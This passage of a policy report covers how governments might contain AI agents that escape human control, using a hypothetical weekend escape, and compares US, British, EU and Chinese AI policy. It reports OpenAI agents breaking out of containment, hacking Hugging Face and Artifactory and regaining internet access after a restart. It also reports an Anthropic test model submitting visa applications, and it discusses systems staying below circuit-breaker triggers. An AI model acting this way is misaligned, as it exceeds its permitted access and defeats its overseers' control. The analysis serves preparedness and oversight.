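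US presidents have stretched emergency laws before. In 2025 Donald Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which doesn't mention tariffs. The Supreme Court ruled against him in February 2026, after importers had paid the tariffs for about a year. Emergencies can also last for decades. The one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

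The power to switch off AI could do more damage than the power to impose tariffs. A president could disable every model except those loyal to him, which would help him carry out the kind of coup that Forethought describes. But refusing to create the power doesn't remove the danger, because a frightened government will improvise one with fewer limits.

A better law would set a lower threshold for demanding information, such as the records of a model's escape, than for switching models off, because demanding information can do much less harm. An order to stop could apply to one named model and lapse after three days unless a judge renewed it. But few judges could tell whether the government's technical evidence was sound, so the court would need its own experts.

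Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers so that politicians don't have to make some of these decisions. American stock exchanges, for example, usually stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day. Circuit-breakers are hard to abuse because nobody has to give the order. He recommends them mainly for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. An AI system working against its operators might learn to stay just below the trigger, so for those cases he wants officials to escalate in steps, each requiring approval from a higher level.

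### Containing the agents

Containment means cutting the agents off from the computers, networks and passwords they depend on, which have different legal owners. The AI company can stop its own machines, but only the Texan and German firms can block access to theirs, and any cloud provider unknowingly hosting a copy of the agents has to find it. OpenAI's agents reached at least two other services besides Hugging Face, so the first list of victims is unlikely to be complete. Somebody has to maintain that list and call everyone on it, and a government cyber agency is better placed to do so than a company they might sue.

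Gruetzemacher distinguishes three levels of response. At the lowest, containment causes damage only within a single data centre. The next level shuts down parts of the cloud or the network. The highest cuts off power and other critical infrastructure, which could endanger billions of people by disrupting food, water and medicine. He suggests moving up a level when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the next level would cause.

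Officials who wait to shut down a network until the damage from AI agents equals the cost of the shutdown would often act too late. Suppose a shutdown would cost $1 billion and take two days to arrange, and the damage is doubling every day. If officials give the order when the damage reaches $1 billion, it will be $4 billion by the time the network goes down. To stop it at $1 billion, they must give the order at $250 million. They should also compare the cost of the shutdown with the damage still to come, since a shutdown can't undo what has already happened. If the agents have done $2 billion of damage but are no longer spreading, officials may have no reason to shut anything down.

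### Finding enough people

An emergency that lasts all weekend must be staffed around the clock. Each post takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff need leave, so keeping six specialists on duty takes about 30. Britain's AI Security Institute, with just over a hundred technical staff, could handle perhaps three such emergencies at once if everybody stopped their normal work, but most countries could not handle one.

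Players in the RAND exercises pointed out that most AI experts work in the private sector, and suggested partnerships with the AI labs. The people who understand an escaped model best, though, work for the company under investigation. Engineers from its competitors would be more independent, but the company will not want to show them its secrets. Organizations outside the AI labs could provide some of the help. After the July escape, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to check parts of its investigation.

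A government can settle most of this in advance by keeping a roster of specialists who have already passed security checks, signed confidentiality agreements and declared their shareholdings. Their employers would agree to release them at a few hours' notice. Estonia does something similar for cyberattacks through its Cyber Defence League, whose volunteers mostly have ordinary jobs in technology. The specialists need regular practice, because an engineer who has never worked with the government will waste much of the first day finding out who does what.

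Responders also need AI models that will help them analyse an attack. During the July breach, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model running on its own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). iTnews (2026) suggests that it did so because of safeguards on commercial models. Safeguards that stop a model from helping hackers may also stop it from analysing what a hacker has done. Governments could arrange for trusted defenders to have access to less restricted models before an attack, so that an American company does not have to rely on a Chinese model during one.

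### Restoring services

By Monday the agents appear to have stopped, and everyone wants to reconnect. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started, because a capable system could have hidden copies of itself. He suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" while investigators check them.

A restart can easily go wrong, even without hidden copies, as OpenAI found in July. After discovering that its agents had taken control of Artifactory, the company blocked the routes they had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and later found a previously unknown flaw. The engineers had fixed the faults they knew about, but the agents were still looking for others. Someone who does not need the test results should decide whether to restart, and for a serious escape that probably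 means someone outside the company.

The German hospital supplier faces the opposite pressure, because every day offline makes work harder for its customers. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate told operators of essential services to be ready to isolate their systems for three months, as iTnews reported. Few hospitals could do that easily. They would need paper records, staff who still know how to use them, and suppliers who can take orders by phone.

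Investigators have to preserve evidence during the emergency. After the July escape, state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep internal documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, according to Axios. But the threat of legal action can make a company more careful about what it admits when other developers need to know which flaw its agents used. Aviation deals with this by keeping safety investigations separate from court decisions about blame, and AI investigators could do the same.

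Preparing for recovery also makes the earlier decisions easier. Ministers who know that the hospitals can manage for weeks without the network can order it shut on Saturday, whereas they would otherwise probably wait until Monday.

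## How the United States, Britain, the EU and China combine the two aims

The outcome of the Friday escape would depend a good deal on which government was alerted. The EU and Britain would have little legal power over an unreleased model in California. Chinese officials could probably get a Chinese company to switch off its machines quickly, if someone was willing to tell them about the escape. The United States matters most because it has the easiest access to the companies and computers behind most of the leading models.

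All four governments promise both growth and safety, so it is easier to judge how they weigh the two from what they refuse to do than from their slogans. Their refusals show which aim they put first when the two conflict.

### The United States before Mythos

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. The title of his AI Action Plan, published that July, began with "Winning the Race". Most of its roughly 90 actions were meant to help the United States lead in AI, for example by removing regulations and speeding up permits for data centres. A smaller part dealt with preparedness. Under those actions, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test frontier models for national security risks, agencies would add AI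 to their plans for responding to cyber incidents, and laboratories with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

The plan did not require developers to test models before releasing them, and the administration tried to stop the states from imposing such duties. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House policy framework published in March 2026 would override state laws and create no new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, attributes this opposition to a fear that overregulation would discourage AI development. Companies have good reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty, but Congress had not passed a federal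 set, so striking down California's law would have removed a duty to report incidents without replacing it.

Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from a group that places technical experts in government, describes how the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model changed the US government's attitude to AI security in April 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice President Vance questioned AI executives about security before the release. Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model. The Treasury had done little on AI until then, but within weeks it was one of the most active departments.

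In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine early versions of their models before release, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements.

### The order Trump would not sign

Officials had an executive order ready by 21 May, but Trump called off the signing. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), a commentator's account, quotes Trump as saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Washington Technology reports the industry had complained of overregulation. According to Horizon, David Sacks, until recently the president's AI adviser, intervened to delay the order.

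Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It asked for up to 30 days of access to a new model instead of 90. The first version would reportedly also have had the government vet models for national security risks. Binary Breakaway notes that the final text doesn't mention vetting.

Trump's worry about the lead had some basis. At AI's recent pace of improvement, a 90-day wait means the tasks that customers' models can complete are about 25% shorter than they would otherwise be, compared with 9% for a 30-day wait. The shortest estimate of the American lead over Chinese open-weight models is also about 90 days. But a company that delays a public release can usually keep using the model for its own research, so the country's real lead would shrink by much less than 90 days. Anthropic had also kept Mythos from the general public without a government order.

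### What the June order does

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* begins by crediting American leadership in AI to talent and to the country's refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". One half of the order deals with defence, and it gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks. Agencies also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could pool the software flaws that AI finds, check them and decide which to repair first. These measures are low-regret because they would also be useful against ordinary hackers.

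The other half deals with what the order calls "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether its model is one, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects military networks, decides using classified tests. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

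Under the order, whether a model is covered depends only on tests of its cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or that was likely to deceive its operators, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places this in a broader shift from AI safety, such as making models share human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. Six weeks after the order, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was a failure of both safety and security.

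The Congressional Research Service also doubts that the order has enough funding. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. A voluntary system also has gaps if a major developer stays out, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. If the government collects sensitive details of many companies' models in one place, foreign spies have a good reason to attack it.

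Staff may be scarcer than money. The order relies heavily on CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks. Horizon says CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. Horizon had an interest in stressing such gaps because it was advertising a fellowship to fill them, but other reports suggest the same. The order also expands Tech Force, which recruits technologists for government, but Washington Technology found that the programme had taken on only ten people by then.

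The order gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role, although CAISI had the agreements with developers and most of the experience testing their models. OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations. The NSA has more hackers and can keep secrets, which is useful for testing models' hacking skills, but it is less suited to explaining its findings to the public.

Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which has a different emphasis. It tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster and make the best ones widely available to their staff. The models must be reliable and controllable, and the Pentagon must review its rules on autonomous weapons. NSPM-11 also tells the NSA to help willing companies protect their models against theft and distillation, and creates a reserve of vetted outside experts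 whom the government can call on. A government would need a similar group if an AI escaped human control. Protecting the models serves both aims, because a thief who copied the weights could catch up with the United States and run the model without its safeguards.

### Voluntary rules with force behind them

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but Congress could still require licences and the president could still use other laws. Within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, according to Horizon. The Congressional Research Service, probably referring to the same case, reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber skills.

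A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. Informal pressure can make the country safer, because a president can respond within days to a model that no law anticipated. But under a licensing law, a company would know the standard and the deadline, and could appeal to a court. Without one, it has to stay on good terms with the White House, and a president could use that dependence to reward friends.

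The US government set out the details of the review in August but did not make them public. According to sources in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies run the review and want model versions as close to launch as possible. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. This spares American companies that publish their weights, but it also excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, whose developers would be unlikely to volunteer them for review anyway.

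The framework reportedly also restricts the company's own employees' use of a model while the government has it. This could help with models that cause trouble before release, as OpenAI's did. It would also make the review much more burdensome for the developer, whose own researchers would lose the use of the model. However, by the time a model is nearly ready for launch, the company has usually been using it internally for some time, so the restriction would come late.

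Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, joined a coalition letter to Trump in September asking for publication. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller labs fear that customers will prefer models with the government's approval. Officials have a fair reason to hide the test questions, because a developer could train a model to fail them on purpose. That doesn't justify hiding who must take part, how long the review lasts or what happens if a model fails.

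### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, after a summer of escapes, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company should have four layers of control:

- staff who monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release
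- a second internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members who receive all the reports

The accord is broader than the June order. It covers biological and chemical threats and asks companies to make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. It is also weaker because it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei describes it as only "a start", while Sacks treats it as proof that the companies have accepted responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text allows that laws might eventually make sense.

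Four layers of checking might have helped at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Four independent layers, each with a 70% chance of catching a fault, would all miss it less than 1% of the time, but these layers are not independent, because the second team, the auditor and the board all rely partly on what the first team records. In the spring of 2026, people saw the agents' message board but did not understand it, and an auditor reading their reports might have made the same mistake.

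Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the head of federal personnel. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says its purpose is to coordinate federal work so that the country continues to lead and all Americans benefit. Clayton, who sees being first as a form of safety, told the Wall Street Journal that the force would assess risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

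The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force asked the president's science advisers to study three subjects: cyberattacks on infrastructure, biological dangers, and control of the models. An order issued four months earlier had left out loss of control. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

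Its leaders warned companies that late notification of incidents and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards). By December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire the outside safety auditors promised in the accord.

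The force has not said what it would do to a company that ignored it. Ferguson's commission, which can sue companies for deceiving the public, might treat a broken promise in the accord as deception. Nobody has tested this, and the commission would have to show that customers had relied on the promise or were likely to.

The clear strength of the American approach is speed. The government had a signed order about two months after the first alarm about Mythos, and outside auditors in less than nine months. The weakness is that the approach depends entirely on one president's view of the risk. Trump dismissed fears about AI in September, and his task force threatened the companies in October. A successor could quickly abandon the whole system, as Trump did with Biden's order.

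### Three proposals in Congress

A law would last longer, but Congress had not passed one by December. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The most important of the summer's bills was the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with bipartisan support. He says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States the global leader in AI. It would have replaced a patchwork of state rules with one national standard. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, lists public reports on each new model, licensed outside verifiers, and penalties of up to $1 million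 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue up to 1.8% of that revenue.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and two more proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which is the opposite of the White House's position.

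| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Trahan, a Democrat; Obernolte is not formally on the new version |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Requires approval before every release of an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets binding standards and can limit how fast capabilities grow | Two Democrats and one Republican |

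Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, by December the US government had something close to a licensing system with no law to define it, six months after an order that disclaimed any such system.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, so the act would cover models like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against others. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models improve and require people to oversee the work, which would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasizes the act's bipartisan support,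 though only one Republican has backed it so far.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, which would fill the gap that IFP's 23 measures leave. Most of the act's other provisions would take 18 months. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, it will be able to complete tasks about six times as long by then. The delay is hard to avoid because someone has to hire evaluators and write standards, but Congress could fund that work before it agrees on the rest of the act.

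According to Hashim and colleagues, Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the odds of a vote. Trump could still veto a bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many more Republicans than have backed any of the three proposals.

### Britain

Britain has mostly tried to attract AI companies, although it has few frontier developers to protect and so might have less reason than the United States to avoid regulation. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 said the country should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" and promised a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030. A month later, Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to show that the institute would focus on crime and national security and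 not on matters such as bias.

The institute is Britain's main AI-specific measure, but companies still give it access voluntarily. A law could give it a right of access, but ministers may fear that companies which now cooperate freely would start sending lawyers instead of engineers. That fear is reasonable for routine testing, but it is a poor reason to go without emergency powers, because a company in trouble is the least likely to cooperate.

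Britain's general preparations are stronger. In the Resilience Action Plan of July 2025, the government promised to keep assessing how well the country could cope with emergencies, help the public and businesses prepare, and strengthen the parts of government that respond. The National Capabilities Assessment of 2026 fulfilled part of that promise by reviewing all 23 of the country's emergency capabilities. Because it covers what the state can do, it avoids some of the problems caused by the risk register's cut-offs and demand for evidence.

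The government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also describes five ways AI might develop. Officials could imagine an emergency in each scenario and ask which of the 23 capabilities would work. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI scenarios behind the assessment, and building some would take a small team a few months. The exercise would probably reveal gaps, because capabilities designed for floods, power cuts and epidemics include little that would help to find and stop a running model.

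In a speech on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham put control of AI at the centre of government policy. His office says he warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a Manchester Compact covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Hallett wanted a committee under the prime minister or deputy prime minister to be responsible for preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country. The new committee could do some of that work for AI if it plans and rehearses for emergencies as well as discussing policy.

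Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers have put them off ever since, and Burnham has not brought forward the AI bill. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come first.

A British law alone would do little to slow a Californian company, and Britain might lose investment or early access to new models. An agreement that included the United States and China would achieve far more. But the G20 works by consensus, so any member can delay or weaken an agreement there, and American officials told the United Nations in 2025 that they rejected global governance of AI. A government that waits for such an agreement lets the least willing country decide when it acts. Parts of the British law would not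 need to wait, such as a power to cut off access to a dangerous model within Britain, because foreign competitors would gain nothing from it until ministers used it.

### The European Union

In November 2023, partly out of concern for their own AI companies, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The EU rejected self-regulation and imposed legal duties on those developers in the 2024 AI Act.

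The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. The Commission can add other models, which partly makes up for the weakness of judging risk by the size of a training run. Developers must tell the Commission within two weeks that a model meets the threshold. They must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model's weights. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

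Most companies that the EU's AI rules affect are American, so the rules hold Europe back less than the United States, but they still have drawbacks for Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld new models from Europe because it found the regulations unpredictable, and a year later it refused to sign the code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. If more developers did the same, European businesses would fall behind in adopting AI, which is the part of the race where they have the best chance.

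Under pressure to loosen its AI Act, the EU has relaxed the rules for ordinary products but kept those aimed at catastrophe. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act, and the Commission refused. Four months later it proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The delay became law in July 2026. The duties for the most capable models stayed, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a few days later. The EU also wants a bigger AI industry of its own. In February 2025 it announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of mostly private money for AI, a tenth of it for very large computing centres.

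The EU prepares for disasters through a separate policy, the Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, whose 30 actions cover every kind of crisis, from war to floods. It encourages households to keep enough supplies for 72 hours, which would help in a blackout whether or not AI had caused it. It also plans shared stockpiles, regular exercises, a crisis hub and minimum standards for services such as hospitals.

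Three days is far less than the three months of isolation that Australia asked its essential services to prepare for, so hospitals need much more than households do. The other gap is between the Commission's AI Office, which would hear about a dangerous model, and its emergency centre, which coordinates fire engines, medicines and rescue teams between countries. An exercise in which the AI Office had to warn the emergency centre would be an inexpensive test of whether they can work together. National governments would also have to take part, because they keep control of their own police, hospitals and armies.

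### China

China's government set out in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its AI Plus policy of August 2025 concentrates on adoption and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% of their potential use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These goals are at least as ambitious as the American ones, though they put less weight on having the best model.

Chinese companies also face more rules than American ones. Since 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public. China's AI industry has grown quickly despite this approval requirement, which counts against the claim that any such requirement must cripple a country's industry. But the assessments focus on what a model says, especially about politics. Checking for forbidden opinions takes much less time than testing for dangerous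 capabilities, and it would not reveal whether a model could escape human control.

China added AI to its national emergency plan in 2025. The plan, which lists the types of emergency and who responds to each, is part of a structure that officials call "One Plan, Three Systems". The three systems are the organisations in charge, the working procedures for warning and response, and the laws that give officials their powers. China built this structure after the 2003 SARS outbreak, and it closely matches what Western governments lack, according to studies of those governments. However, listing AI in the plan does not prove that officials know how to respond to an AI emergency, and China has not published an AI response plan that outsiders could judge.

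The same structure was in place when Covid-19 appeared. China closed Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, almost overnight, but three weeks earlier police there had reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. An engineer at a Chinese lab who found that a model had escaped might hesitate to report it for fear of similar treatment. Officials cannot act until someone reports the problem, so the government's ability to give orders is less useful than it looks.

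China has put off a comprehensive AI law, which was on the government's legislative programme in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025. According to the news site ifeng, the country's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, but it gave no date for a law. The agency's main job is economic growth, so it may produce rules that suit developers, but its support for safety standards makes it harder for other ministries to dismiss safety as a foreign idea.

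That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* explains the party's thinking to its own officials, so the essay is better evidence of a change in view than a speech to foreigners would be, though it does not set policy. In September China had dismissed the American companies' proposal to slow down as a "Cold War tactic". A government can fear losing control of AI and still believe that its rival is using that fear to stay ahead.

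### The four compared

Whom each government worries about driving away explains these choices better than how many frontier companies it has. Britain and the EU both have few such companies, but only the EU passed binding rules. The United States and China both have many, but China checks models before release by law, while the United States does so through agreements and pressure. The US government listens to its developers, and Britain worries about the companies and allies it depends on. The EU can rely on companies wanting to sell to its 450 million people, while China puts the party's own control first.

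| | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Keep the lead and secure American systems | Be an AI maker while humans stay in control | Safe AI and a larger European industry | Be the main centre of AI innovation by 2030 |
| Main things built | Voluntary model reviews, cyber clearinghouse, Super Intelligence Force | AI Security Institute, review of 23 emergency capabilities | Legal duties for the most capable models, general crisis strategy | Checks before public launch, AI in the emergency plan |
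| Refused or postponed | Mandatory licensing, 90-day access, a public framework | The AI bill | Refused self-regulation, postponed high-risk duties | Postponed a general AI law, dismissed the American slowdown proposal |
| Power over a dangerous model | Older laws, such as export controls | Emergency regulations, not yet drafted | Can restrict or recall models on the European market | Broad, but dependent on honest reporting |
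| What gives way first | Binding rules that developers oppose | Laws that might drive companies away | Rules for ordinary products | Openness about what has gone wrong |
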